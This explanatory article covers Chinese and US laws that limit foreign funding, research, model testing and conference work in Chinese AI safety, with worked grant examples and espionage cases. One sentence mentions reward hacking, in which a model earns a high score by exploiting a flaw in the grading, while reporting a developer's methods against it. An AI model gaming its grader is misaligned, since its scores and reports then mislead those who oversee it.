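# Chinese and US legal constraints on foreign participation in Chinese AI safety work

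## AI safety work in China and the two legal systems a foreign participant meets

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In China it ranges from checking whether a model will help someone make a dangerous chemical to drafting rules for the companies that train such models. Foreigners take part in much of this work by funding it, writing papers with Chinese colleagues, testing Chinese models, or attending the country's main AI conference in Shanghai in July.

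Chinese and US law both limit what foreign participants can do. China regulates foreign non-profits, espionage, data and technology exports. The United States regulates exports, dealings with companies on its restricted lists, investment and federally funded research, and some of its rules apply to non-Americans who have never been to the country. Legislators and officials wrote most of these rules for other purposes, and as of early December 2026 neither country had a law that bars foreigners from Chinese AI safety work as such. Whether a project needs permission or breaks the law depends on particular features, such as the source of its money or the laboratory it works with.

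### Who does the work

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in AI safety. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, and its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments announced in 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA mainly speaks for China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, showed few signs of testing models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, and its relationship to the government is unclear. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A foreigner who wants to work with CnAISDA will therefore probably sign an agreement with one of its members. CnAISDA was still active in July 2026,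 when it organised a meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's notice of a *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

Testing happens inside the member institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Their tests cover catastrophic risks, such as help with dangerous chemicals, and output that the government considers harmful to the national image. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a foreigner should find out which is meant before joining an *anquan* project. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

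Tsinghua has several groups. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, heads the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, leads an institute on international AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

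Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation outside the university system, makes many of the connections between Chinese and foreign researchers. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

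Chinese developers also do safety work. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua and makes the GLM models, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The US Commerce Department has since put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive items covered by US export rules without a licence. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Developers release many of the strongest Chinese models as open weights, posting the parameters for anyone to download. Flaws in these models can therefore affect people far from China, which is one reason foreigners want to be involved in the safety work.

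### How foreigners take part

There are six main forms of participation, and the legal questions differ enough that it is worth keeping them apart.

A foundation in London or San Francisco can fund Chinese safety work by giving a grant to a research group or paying for a workshop. An investment fund can also buy a stake in a Chinese developer, but that is a separate legal matter, even if the money ends up paying for the same safety team.

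Research in China includes interviews, fieldwork and periods of study or employment at a Chinese institution. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents. Xue Lan is also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a Tsinghua master's programme where about 80 percent of students come from outside China, so foreign researchers are not rare in Beijing.

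Chinese and foreign researchers have been writing papers together for a fairly long time. Yao and Xue joined the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others in writing a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor alongside people from the Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley and Oxford.

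Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it at home without a Chinese partner, but testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. It also usually requires exchanging unpublished results, some of which may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. China's own testing schemes seem to be built for domestic firms. For example, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, describes an invitation to Chinese companies to register.

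Technical advice is unpublished help with a practical problem. An engineer might explain to a Chinese laboratory why its filter against biological misuse fails, or how to protect model weights from theft. People often give such advice on a call or over dinner, without a contract, and may not think of it as a transaction.

Conferences are the most visible form of participation. The World AI Conference in Shanghai was almost entirely domestic until 2025, when, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it drew more international visitors. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event reported that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety that year. Speakers at Concordia AI's forum there in 2026 included Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Xue Lan, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. A visit can count as research as well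 as attendance, as when Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) published an analysis based on theirs in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

### How each system reaches a person

Chinese law applies mainly according to where an activity takes place. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016) covers whatever overseas NGOs do in mainland China, regardless of the nationality of the person running the project. An overseas NGO is a non-profit body, such as a foundation or think tank, lawfully set up outside the mainland, so a Hong Kong foundation counts as one. The *Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration* also use location, defining a technology export as a transfer out of Chinese territory by trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A Beijing laboratory that sends unpublished code to a co-author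 in Toronto could be exporting technology even if nobody pays for it.

The other main feature of the Chinese system is that much of it operates through the Chinese partner, as in that example, where the duty falls on the laboratory. For a short project by an overseas NGO with no office in China, the Chinese partner files the paperwork. The National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) obliges all Chinese enterprises, public institutions and social organisations to guard against espionage. A foreign participant may never deal with an official and may encounter the law only through a colleague, for instance when a professor says that the university has to approve an interview first. A foreigner who misjudges these rules can leave China, while the professor remains there, exposed to legal consequences.

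The Counterespionage Law also covers acts by overseas organisations and individuals, by people they instigate or fund, and by Chinese parties who collude with them. Someone who commissions research in China from Geneva may therefore still be subject to it.

American export law applies to items rather than places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how, including those with military uses. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of these regulations, covers every item located in the United States and US-origin items "wherever located". It also covers some foreign-made products, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled American content or because they were made with specified American technology. Lawyers call all of these items "subject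 to the EAR". If a Dutch citizen carries American software from Amsterdam to Beijing, the regulations still apply because the software is of US origin.

The recipient's identity also matters. Software that could go to most Chinese universities without a licence may need one if it goes to a company on the Entity List. The recipient's nationality can matter even when nothing leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The release can be spoken, and the Bureau's *Part 730*, a general introduction to the regulations, gives an oral briefing as an example.

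US law can also apply because of the nationality of the person giving help. The EAR restricts what Americans do anywhere in the world only for particular ends, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, missiles and certain military-intelligence uses. The Treasury's sanctions and investment rules bind Americans abroad much more broadly.

A European who works in Beijing on a European foundation's project and uses an unpublished American tool for testing models is subject to both Chinese and US law. Chinese law applies because the project takes place in the mainland, and further Chinese rules apply if results leave the country. US law applies because of the tool. If the researcher gives it to a listed developer, a US licence may be needed, even though no American has taken part. If the tool were already posted online for anyone to use, most of the US constraints would disappear, because the EAR generally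 does not cover published information, meaning information open to the public without restriction. The Chinese constraints would still apply. If an American did the same work with a purely European tool, the US export rules on items would probably not apply, but the rules on US persons would.

A participant who satisfies one government must still satisfy the other separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in Part 734 of its regulations that complying with them does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. There is no joint office where a participant could clear a project with both governments.

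### The agencies and what they can require

In China, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, registers overseas NGOs and supervises their activities. It was also the main drafter of the law it administers, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. This suggests that the government treats foreign non-profits as a matter for the police as well as the ministries of education or science.

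The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, investigates espionage and also takes an interest in AI security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a guide the ministry issued in March 2026 on the risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent program. A foreigner in China who studies such risks is working on a subject the ministry already follows.

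The Ministry of Commerce, together with the science ministry, issues the Export catalogue, which lists technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises data transfers abroad and regulates AI services offered to the Chinese public.

In the United States, BIS decides on export licences and helps maintain the Entity List. The Treasury administers sanctions, including the list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), with whom Americans may have almost no dealings. It also oversees the rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal breaches of export and sanctions law and runs a programme that limits the transfer of bulk sensitive personal data to China. Agencies that fund research add their own conditions to grants.

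These agencies can impose three kinds of requirement. A licence is permission that a person must obtain before acting, and the agency can refuse it. A filing is a notice with supporting documents. The person need not wait for a licence, but the agency may still object and stop the activity. A prohibition bars the activity, and no ordinary application can lift it.

The Export catalogue has one list of prohibited technologies and another of restricted ones that can go abroad with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who stressed this difference when the two ministries published a draft revision in October. The Entity List is formally a licence requirement, though people often describe it as a blacklist or a ban. How close it comes to a ban depends on how often BIS refuses licences.

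Most trade involves none of the three. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in Part 730 of its regulations that only a relatively small percentage of the exports and reexports they cover need a licence application. But that percentage covers American trade with the whole world, so it offers limited reassurance to someone working on advanced AI with a Chinese laboratory.

The table below shows which laws can, in some cases, apply to each of the six forms of participation. An entry does not mean that the activity is unlawful or needs a licence.

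| Form of participation | Chinese law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Overseas NGO law; Counterespionage Law | Sanctions; investment rules; conditions on federal grants |
| Research in China | Counterespionage Law; Overseas NGO law; data rules | EAR, for software and know-how brought along; conditions on federal grants |
| Joint papers | Data rules; Export catalogue | EAR, for unpublished material; sanctions; conditions on federal grants |
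| Model testing | Data and vulnerability rules; Export catalogue | EAR, including the Entity List; Justice Department data rules; orders on access to American models and computing power |
| Technical advice | Counterespionage Law; Export catalogue, if know-how leaves China | EAR, including deemed exports and the Entity List; sanctions |
| Conferences | Overseas NGO law, if an overseas non-profit organises the event; countermeasures against foreign sanctions | Sanctions; EAR, for unpublished material |

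## Funding or running a project in China: the Overseas NGO Management Law

The Overseas NGO Management Law requires an overseas NGO to register or file papers with the Chinese police before it runs a project in the mainland or pays a Chinese organisation to run one. The standing committee of the National People's Congress adopted the law in April 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. The official English translation is the Beijing Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018).

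### Whom the law covers

Under Article 2, the law covers only organisations that are both non-profit and non-governmental. It applies to a London charity that pays for a model evaluation in Beijing, but not to a British company that buys the same evaluation. On the article's wording, it also does not apply to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Chinese espionage, data and export rules can still apply to all three.

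Article 3 lists the fields open to overseas NGOs, including science, education, health and the economy. AI safety is not on the list, but testing whether a model helps people make nerve agents is fairly clearly science. A project on how China should regulate developers is harder to classify. Article 5 bars overseas NGOs from engaging in or financing political activities in the mainland, and the law does not define "political". Chinese non-profits lobby their own government, and the *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington found no formal rule against it. A foreign foundation that paid for the lobbying could still be financing political activity.

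Article 5 also bars overseas NGOs from financing profit-making activities. The ban could cover a grant that pays a commercial developer's engineers to improve a product, even if the improvement is a safety filter.

The Ministry of Public Security and provincial police bureaus register and supervise overseas NGOs. Under Articles 41 and 42, officers may enter premises, copy documents, examine bank accounts and ask a court to freeze an account. These powers extend to any organisation or individual connected with the case, so police investigating a grant can examine the recipient's records as well as the donor's.

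### Opening a representative office

An overseas NGO that wants a lasting presence can register a representative office. It must have existed and done substantive work abroad for more than two years, which rules out quite a few young AI safety organisations. It must then find a professional supervisory unit, the Chinese government department or approved body that will sponsor the office. Once the sponsor agrees, the NGO has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide.

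The process generally takes six to twelve months, according to *Hope Is With the People*, a critical commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank. Most of the difficulty is in finding a sponsor. The police publish a directory of eligible sponsors, and Beijing's version dates from October 2024, but the departments listed have no obligation to accept. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes their reluctance to vague duties and worries about liability for the foreign groups' actions. The China Association for Science and Technology, which the firm names as an eligible sponsor, would be an obvious one for an AI safety group to approach.

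An office's sponsor must approve its plan of activities each year, a Chinese accounting firm must audit its accounts, and the police inspect it annually. The office may not solicit donations in mainland China. It has no legal personality of its own, so the parent organisation abroad bears the liability.

### Filing for a temporary activity

An NGO without an office can carry out a "temporary activity" with a Chinese partner. Article 16 requires the partner to be a state organ, a people's organisation (such as the official trade union federation), a public institution or a social organisation. Public institutions include public universities and state research institutes. Social organisations are registered non-profits, such as foundations and membership associations.

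The Chinese partner obtains whatever approvals its own rules require and files the documents with the local police at least 15 days before the activity starts. No sponsor is needed. The activity may last at most one year, after which the partner must file again. Morgan Lewis and ICNL treat this limit as general, although the official English translation places it in a passage about disaster relief, which could suggest that it applies only there.

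Temporary activities can last a year. ICNL's *FAQ* on the law found that, among filings from January to November 2017, about a third were for events or exchanges of less than a month and another third were for projects of eleven or twelve months. The law does not define the smallest activity that requires a filing, and foreign groups wondered whether a single meeting in Beijing about an existing project needed one.

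In principle the police do not have to approve a filing, but in practice the NGO needs confirmation that its papers are complete, and ICNL notes that the police can delay the process by asking for more papers. Foreign groups have also told ICNL that some bureaus do not accept a filing at all, which has the same effect as denying approval.

### Who may take the money

Article 32 also bars organisations and individuals in mainland China from accepting money or a commission from an overseas NGO that has neither registered nor filed, or acting as its agent. If a professor takes a stipend from such an NGO, both the professor and the NGO are in breach.

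An NGO with an office in China must pay for its work there through the office's bank account. An NGO without one must pay through its Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep separate books for the project. Article 22 prohibits any other channel. Foreign-exchange controls also apply.

Chinese charities that take foreign money also have to report it. Since September 2024, the amended Charity Law has required them to disclose cooperation with overseas organisations and individuals in their annual reports, though ICNL points out that the provision does not define "cooperation". According to a separate ICNL country note, Chinese non-profits have also generally had to report foreign contacts to the authorities and, in some cases, get prior approval for a foreign donation.

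It is unclear whether the law applies to foreign money spent outside the mainland, such as a foundation's payment for a Chinese non-profit's staff to attend a safety workshop in Singapore. Article 2 covers only activities in the mainland, but ICNL reports that some provincial police bureaus have applied the law to foreign funding of this kind. It is uncertain how common this is. The German Marshall Fund asserts that the police ministry has unlawfully confiscated grants from foreign bodies with no activities in China, but gives no specific case. The safest course for a funder is probably to have the Chinese institution ask its local police before any travel is booked.

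The penalties fall on both sides.

| Breach | Overseas NGO and its staff | Chinese partner or recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from a registration or filing, for example by using the wrong bank account or working outside the stated scope (Article 45) | Warning or order to stop; confiscation of illegal gains; in serious cases loss of the registration or a ban on the activity | The same warning, order and confiscation for the partner |
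| Acting or paying without registering or filing, or continuing after the deadline (Article 46) | Order to stop; confiscation; warning; in serious cases up to 10 days' detention for those directly responsible | The same, for anyone who knowingly cooperates |
| Political activity, illegally obtaining state secrets, or spreading information that endangers national security (Article 47) | Loss of the registration or a ban on the activity; up to 15 days' detention if there is no crime, and prosecution if there is | Liability under general police and criminal law |

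An NGO that loses its registration or is banned may not return for five years. If it breaches Article 47, the ministry can put it on an "unwelcome list" and exclude it permanently. The authorities can also order foreign staff to leave the country or deport them.

### A grant to a university, then to a company

Suppose a London foundation, active since 2020, wants to pay computer scientists at a public university in Beijing to test whether open-weight models would help users with biological weapons. The project would start on 1 September 2027 and last a year.

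1. The foundation chooses its route. It is old enough to open an office, but finding a sponsor for one project would be a lot of work. Morgan Lewis recommends temporary filings as a fairly low-risk way to build a record with a possible sponsor. The drawback is that a second year of testing will need a new filing, which the police may treat differently.

2. It finds a partner. The university qualifies as a public institution. The lead professor does not, because Article 16 lists only organisations, so an enthusiastic professor whose university will not sign is of no use. The university's own charitable foundation could take the role instead, as ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes Nankai University's foundation in Tianjin doing with more than ten foreign NGOs.

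3. The two sides sign an agreement and collect the papers. These include proof that the London foundation legally exists, the purpose, place and dates of the project, its costs and sources of funding, the partner's bank details and the university's approvals. Nankai's foundation had to make an urgent request to the Tianjin police because its foreign donors did not have time to prepare such papers, and agreements had stalled. The contract is another place to go wrong. Article 20 forbids conditions that break Chinese law, so a clause obliging the university to send every raw result to London could be a problem if data rules restrict the transfer.

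4. The university files with the Beijing police by 17 August 2027. Officers may ask for more documents or decline to accept the filing. They can also stop the project later if they decide that it harms national security or China's interests under Article 5. A project on biological weapons might well get a closer look than one on, say, traffic forecasting.

5. The foundation pays the university's account named in the filing. It cannot send a fee to the professor's personal account or reimburse a student by direct transfer. Payment may be slow. The German Marshall Fund reports that each grant by Give2Asia, an American organisation that channels donations to China and has registered there, takes three to four months to get full approval.

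6. The team finishes by 31 August 2028, and the two sides report in writing to the police on the work and the spending by 30 September. If the testing overruns, the university must file again before the year is up, since continuing after the deadline counts as an offence under Article 46.

An American foundation would also have to comply with US tax and sanctions rules, and any staff it sends to Beijing would be subject to China's Counterespionage Law.

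Small safety groups in Beijing often register as companies because company status needs no sponsor. The foundation cannot fund such a group through the filing route, which fails at step 2 because companies are not on the list of eligible partners. Calling the grant a service contract does not help, because Article 9 prohibits an unfiled NGO from "entrusting" work to a Chinese organisation as well as from financing it.

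The foundation could file with the university as partner and let the university subcontract some of the testing to the company. The law does not expressly forbid this. But if the company does most of the work, the police could reasonably see the university as a conduit, and Article 9 also bans covert financing. Opening a representative office might not solve the problem. Article 32 only prohibits taking money from NGOs that have not registered or filed, but ICNL reads the law as making groups registered as businesses ineligible for any foreign NGO funding, and the ban on financing profit-making activities gives officials another ground for refusal.

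The group could register as a non-profit instead, but it would normally need its own sponsor. ICNL estimates that one-third to two-thirds of grassroots groups cannot register. A draft regulation from 2018 would let science and technology organisations register without a sponsor, but the government has not approved it. So a foreign charity may be able to fund a large state university fairly easily, but not an independent group that might do the work better.

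### Exchanges between universities and research institutes

Article 53 requires overseas schools, hospitals, academic organisations, and research institutes in the natural sciences and engineering technology to follow "relevant regulations of the State" when they work with Chinese bodies of the same kinds. In practice, this has meant older rules from the education ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet. ICNL observes that the wording suggests an exemption from the law but does not state one.

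A computer science department in Toronto running a joint project with Tsinghua University can plausibly rely on Article 53. The London foundation in the example cannot, because it is not an academic body. Article 2 names think tanks as overseas NGOs, so a policy institute that studies AI governance should assume the ordinary rules apply. A technical non-profit that tests models could argue it is an engineering research institute, though the law does not define that term.

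Mark Sidel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China* (November 2021) that even projects clearly covered by Article 53 had lost most of their protection. He traces the article, the one significant change to the draft law before adoption, to objections from Chinese universities and research bodies, which wanted to keep their existing approval channel and some distance from the police. In 2018 and 2019, the Ministry of Public Security held joint meetings and training sessions across the country to bring universities into the police-run system. Universities then wrote their own rules for work with overseas non-profits. Even a small project could need approval from several levels of the university's Communist Party and academic leadership, a review by its internal security office, and further review by outside police and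 education officials. Sidel concluded that the police and university controls together had shut down most collaboration.

His account of the mechanism has some independent support. In January 2019 the security office of Qufu Normal University explained the law, including the two routes, in its campus safety bulletin (*境外非政府组织境内活动管理法实施两周年*, 2019). Qufu Normal is a provincial teacher-training university and not an obvious centre of foreign influence, which suggests that the campaign went well beyond elite institutions. His conclusion about the result looks too strong for AI research today. He was writing while China's borders were largely closed because of Covid, and Chinese and foreign AI researchers have since met in Shanghai in large numbers and written papers together. A foreign university should still expect its Chinese colleagues to need internal permission, and should allow months for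 it.

### Local sponsors in Shanghai

Shanghai has tried to make sponsors easier to find for the overseas organisations it wants to attract. Rules for Pudong, the district that contains much of the city's financial and technology industry, run from January 2025 to the end of 2029. They cover overseas non-profits "of an economic or scientific nature", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong issues regulation to attract intl economic organizations* (2024). An organisation that opens its office in Pudong's part of the free trade zone may ask the zone's administrative committee to act as sponsor. The organisation may also charge reasonable fees for registered non-profit activities, which matters to a body that wants income from training or certification.

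Lin-gang, a newer development area inside the zone, went further in January 2026. Its administration will itself sponsor technology organisations, and economic ones outside finance and taxation, until the end of 2028. The Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang issues new policies for international organizations* (2026) offers organisations up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) to set up there and covers half the cost of a global event, up to 2 million yuan. It also promises easier access to the global internet for research. The administration will help organisations without an office in China with temporary filings, but they still need an eligible Chinese partner.

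These rules probably offer the most promising route for a technical AI safety organisation that wants an office. They do not replace the national law, and the police still decide on registration. The local governments also want organisations that benefit local industry. Pudong's rules are for those that fit its industrial and value chains, and Lin-gang's larger rewards depend on contributions to its leading industries. In *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第030号提案的答复* (2025), the Pudong New Area Commerce Commission counted 46 international economic organisations in the district, including the Shanghai offices of the World Association of Nuclear Operators and of the international council for the testing, inspection and certification industry. A body that sets standards for testing AI models would fit in well with these organisations, while a group that campaigns for limits on AI development would have a much harder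 time.

### Why Beijing wanted the law, and what followed

When the vice-minister of public security presented the draft in December 2014, he praised overseas NGOs for their contribution to Chinese public welfare. According to Yang (2016), in *关于《中华人民共和国境外非政府组织管理法（草案）》的说明*, the aim was to bring all their activities under legal management, protect their rights and guide them towards work that benefits China. Sidel adds that the new National Security Commission had told the ministry that year to build a system of control quickly. According to the bulletin from Qufu Normal University, nearly 10,000 overseas NGOs were active in China, and the great majority had done good, but a very few had tried to endanger social stability and national security.

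The government's position has some basis. Foreign non-profits had worked in China for decades without a comprehensive law, and the Overseas NGO Law gave those it accepted a recognised status. Critics object mainly to who runs the system and how much discretion officials have. ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) called the discretion "a feature, not a bug", since it let local officials keep out unwelcome groups or subjects without a written ban.

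The number of offices has grown slowly. In 2017 the journalist Nectar Gan reported that only about 1 percent of the foreign NGOs believed to be in China had registered. Sidel counted 591 registrations by late 2021, and Morgan Lewis counts 728 existing offices in March 2026. The firm also reports 62 new offices in 2025, a five-year high, 15 of them in Shanghai. Temporary filings rose from 3,755 in Sidel's count to 6,265 in the German Marshall Fund's count from the second half of 2024.

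These totals include many organisations quite unlike an AI safety charity. ChinaFile found that trade and industry associations made up nearly 80 percent of the offices registered in 2021, and that about half of all temporary activities had some connection with education.

The German Marshall Fund cites two figures as evidence of withdrawal: 86 organisations that closed their registered offices, and an earlier population of between 1,000 and 6,000 foreign NGOs. The comparison is rough, because the older figure includes unregistered groups and the newer one leaves out those that work through temporary filings. Some organisations, including Colombia's coffee growers' federation, left without a stated reason. The change in subject matter is more informative. Environmental work was the largest field in 2012 but ranked seventh by 2022, and the Fund found no foreign NGO still working on human rights.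 Sidel also describes groups that left or cut back sharply, and very few remaining projects on legal reform or women's rights. The law seems to have changed which foreign non-profits work in China more than it has driven them out, and technical AI safety is closer to the favoured subjects than to the unwelcome ones.

Few enforcement cases have been published, and the best-known ones do not involve AI. In January 2019 police in Shenzhen detained Cheung Kam Hung, the head of a Hong Kong group that supports LGBT people and HIV prevention, for three days (ChinaFile, *What happens if public security decides a foreign NGO representative office is*). That November the foreign ministry announced that Beijing police had punished the American group Asia Catalyst, the first formally announced punishment of a foreign NGO under the law (ChinaFile, *Chinese Government Says it Has 'Punished' U.S. NGO under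 the Foreign NGO*, 2019). The ministry dated the offence to March 2018 and did not specify the penalty. The China Project found in police ministry data that Asia Catalyst had made a filing at some point (*First U.S. NGO accused of breaking the Overseas NGO Law*), so a filing does not guarantee that a group will avoid punishment. In April 2021 police in a Tibetan area of Sichuan warned the Australian charity Nying-Jey Projects for working without permission (ChinaFile, *Police Issue Administrative Warning to Australian NGO, Global Times Reports*, 2021). Cases that end with a phone call to the Chinese partner would not be among those published.

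It is not clear how many foreign AI safety organisations have registered an office, filed an activity or stayed out. Neither Morgan Lewis nor ChinaFile names one, but they sort organisations into broad fields, and a safety project could easily be listed under science or education. The Ministry of Public Security publishes registered offices and filed activities on its website, so a funder considering its first grant can search for similar organisations and see which Chinese partners they used.

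## Interviews and field research: the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law

The Counterespionage Law matters to researchers who interview people in Beijing, even if no foundation is paying for the trip. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the law in April 2023, and the changes took effect on 1 July. The revision widened the definition of espionage and gave state security officers more power over people who may have useful information, including those they do not suspect of anything.

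### What counts as espionage

Most of Article 4 deals with familiar kinds of spying, such as working for a foreign intelligence agency or hacking government networks. One paragraph requires no link to an intelligence agency and covers any overseas organisation or individual who steals, spies out, illegally buys or illegally provides state secrets, intelligence, or other material, including data, that is "related to national security or interests". The article ends with "other espionage activities", which the law does not define.

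The 2014 version covered only state secrets and intelligence. The official translation of the category added in 2023 uses the phrase "security or interests", but the Chinese text joins the two with "and", which makes it slightly harder to argue that any government interest is enough. The law defines neither term. Pillsbury, an American law firm, concluded that information in this category now has the protection previously given to state secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US agency that warns American organisations about foreign spying, told academics and companies that any document could be considered relevant.

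Both are right that the category is broad, but the law also requires a particular act, such as stealing, spying out or illegally providing something in that category. A professor who explains a published paper has done none of these. However, "spying out" is a matter of judgment, and an investigator could describe persistent questioning that way.

The change was also smaller than it looks. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court had already defined "intelligence", for criminal cases, as matters that concern national security and interests and are unpublished or should not be public. In 2022, under the old law, a Beijing court sentenced the British businessman Ian Stones to five years in prison for illegally providing intelligence abroad.

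In its August 2022 explanation of the draft, the legislature's committee said the revision was needed because the concept of espionage was unclear and officers lacked administrative powers. The revision did much more to expand those powers than to clarify the concept.

State secrets are a narrower category. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines them as matters vital to national security and interests that officials have identified through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a given period. Under Article 38 of the Counterespionage Law, the secrecy authorities can determine during an investigation whether something was a state secret or intelligence, so a researcher who saw no secrecy mark on a document may learn its status only long after the interview.

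The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May that year, also mentions "work secrets". Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes these as matters that are not state secrets but would have an adverse effect if disclosed, and says the law does not define them clearly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the law leaves them to separate rules, mainly for government bodies and related entities, and that the term already appeared in the 2005 Civil Servant Law. The main duty therefore falls on Chinese officials and staff.

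A foreigner may still come across work secrets, because much Chinese safety work takes place in state-backed institutions. For example, a draft testing standard from a government institute could be a work secret. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* advises foreign companies that deal with such institutions to consider the secrecy rules too, which seems sensible advice for research groups.

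### What investigators can do

The Counterespionage Law lets state security officers inspect the phones, laptops and software of "relevant" individuals and organisations, who need not be suspects. Officers can also obtain documents and data, and whoever holds the material must cooperate. Both powers require approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above. Officers can summon a person who has violated the law for questioning, normally for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases that may lead to detention or a criminal charge. The law requires two officers for these measures and a recording of important searches and seizures, but not a court's approval.

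A researcher's laptop is probably their greatest security risk, because the notes on it can identify everyone they interviewed. Article 32 obliges people to provide truthful information when officers investigate espionage, and it makes no exception for promises of confidentiality. A foreign university's ethics board may require researchers to make such a promise, but they cannot be sure of keeping it in China. Refusing access to data is a separate offence under Article 59.

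Provincial state security offices can stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving China, including foreigners. The Ministry of State Security can also stop a Chinese citizen who might harm national security after leaving, even if it does not suspect that person of a crime.

If the conduct does not amount to a crime, Article 54 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or up to five times the illegal gains if these reach 50,000 yuan. For organisations, the fine is up to 500,000 yuan, or up to five times the illegal gains if these reach 500,000 yuan. Anyone who knowingly helps with money, information or premises faces the same penalties. Unlawfully holding classified material can bring up to ten days' detention. The Ministry of State Security can order a foreigner to leave or deport them. Deportation carries a ten-year ban on return and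 cannot be appealed.

The Criminal Law sets far heavier penalties. Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign body normally carries five to ten years in prison, with less for minor cases and up to life for the most serious. Spying for an intelligence agency normally carries at least ten years, and the gravest offences can carry the death penalty.

### The cases since 2023

Three cases made foreign companies nervous about the revised law, although all three began before it took effect. On 20 March 2023 officers raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees, all of whom had been released by March 2025. In July 2023 the city's statistics bureau took about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) from the firm in fines and confiscated income for conducting foreign-related surveys without approval. The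 published penalty came under survey rules that also apply to academics and non-profits. Under rules dating from 2004, a foreign organization generally has to commission surveys in China through a licensed Chinese agency.

In May 2023 state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects paying clients with industry experts. It also reported that a researcher at a state-owned company, who had advised clients through Capvision, had been sentenced to six years in prison for passing on state secrets and intelligence. The case suggests that Chinese engineers who agree to interviews may also risk prosecution.

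In the third case, the authorities detained an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, in March 2023. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage, according to Japan's ambassador. The court heard the case in private, so other foreigners can learn little from it about which conduct to avoid.

Official accounts of later enforcement give few details about ordinary research. Liu (2024), in *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*, cited a case involving an alleged British intelligence operation as the notable success of the first year. A more useful case appears in *多维度较量!国家安全机关公布境外窃密“新领域”* (2024), in which *Global Times* described a crackdown in 2022 and 2023 on foreign theft of seed technology. Officers investigated nearly 100 people. One company manager had sold five parent strains of rice, under the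 label of cooperative seed production, to a business that the authorities said a foreign intelligence agency had set up in China. The seeds were commercial research material, and unreleased model weights could plausibly receive the same treatment.

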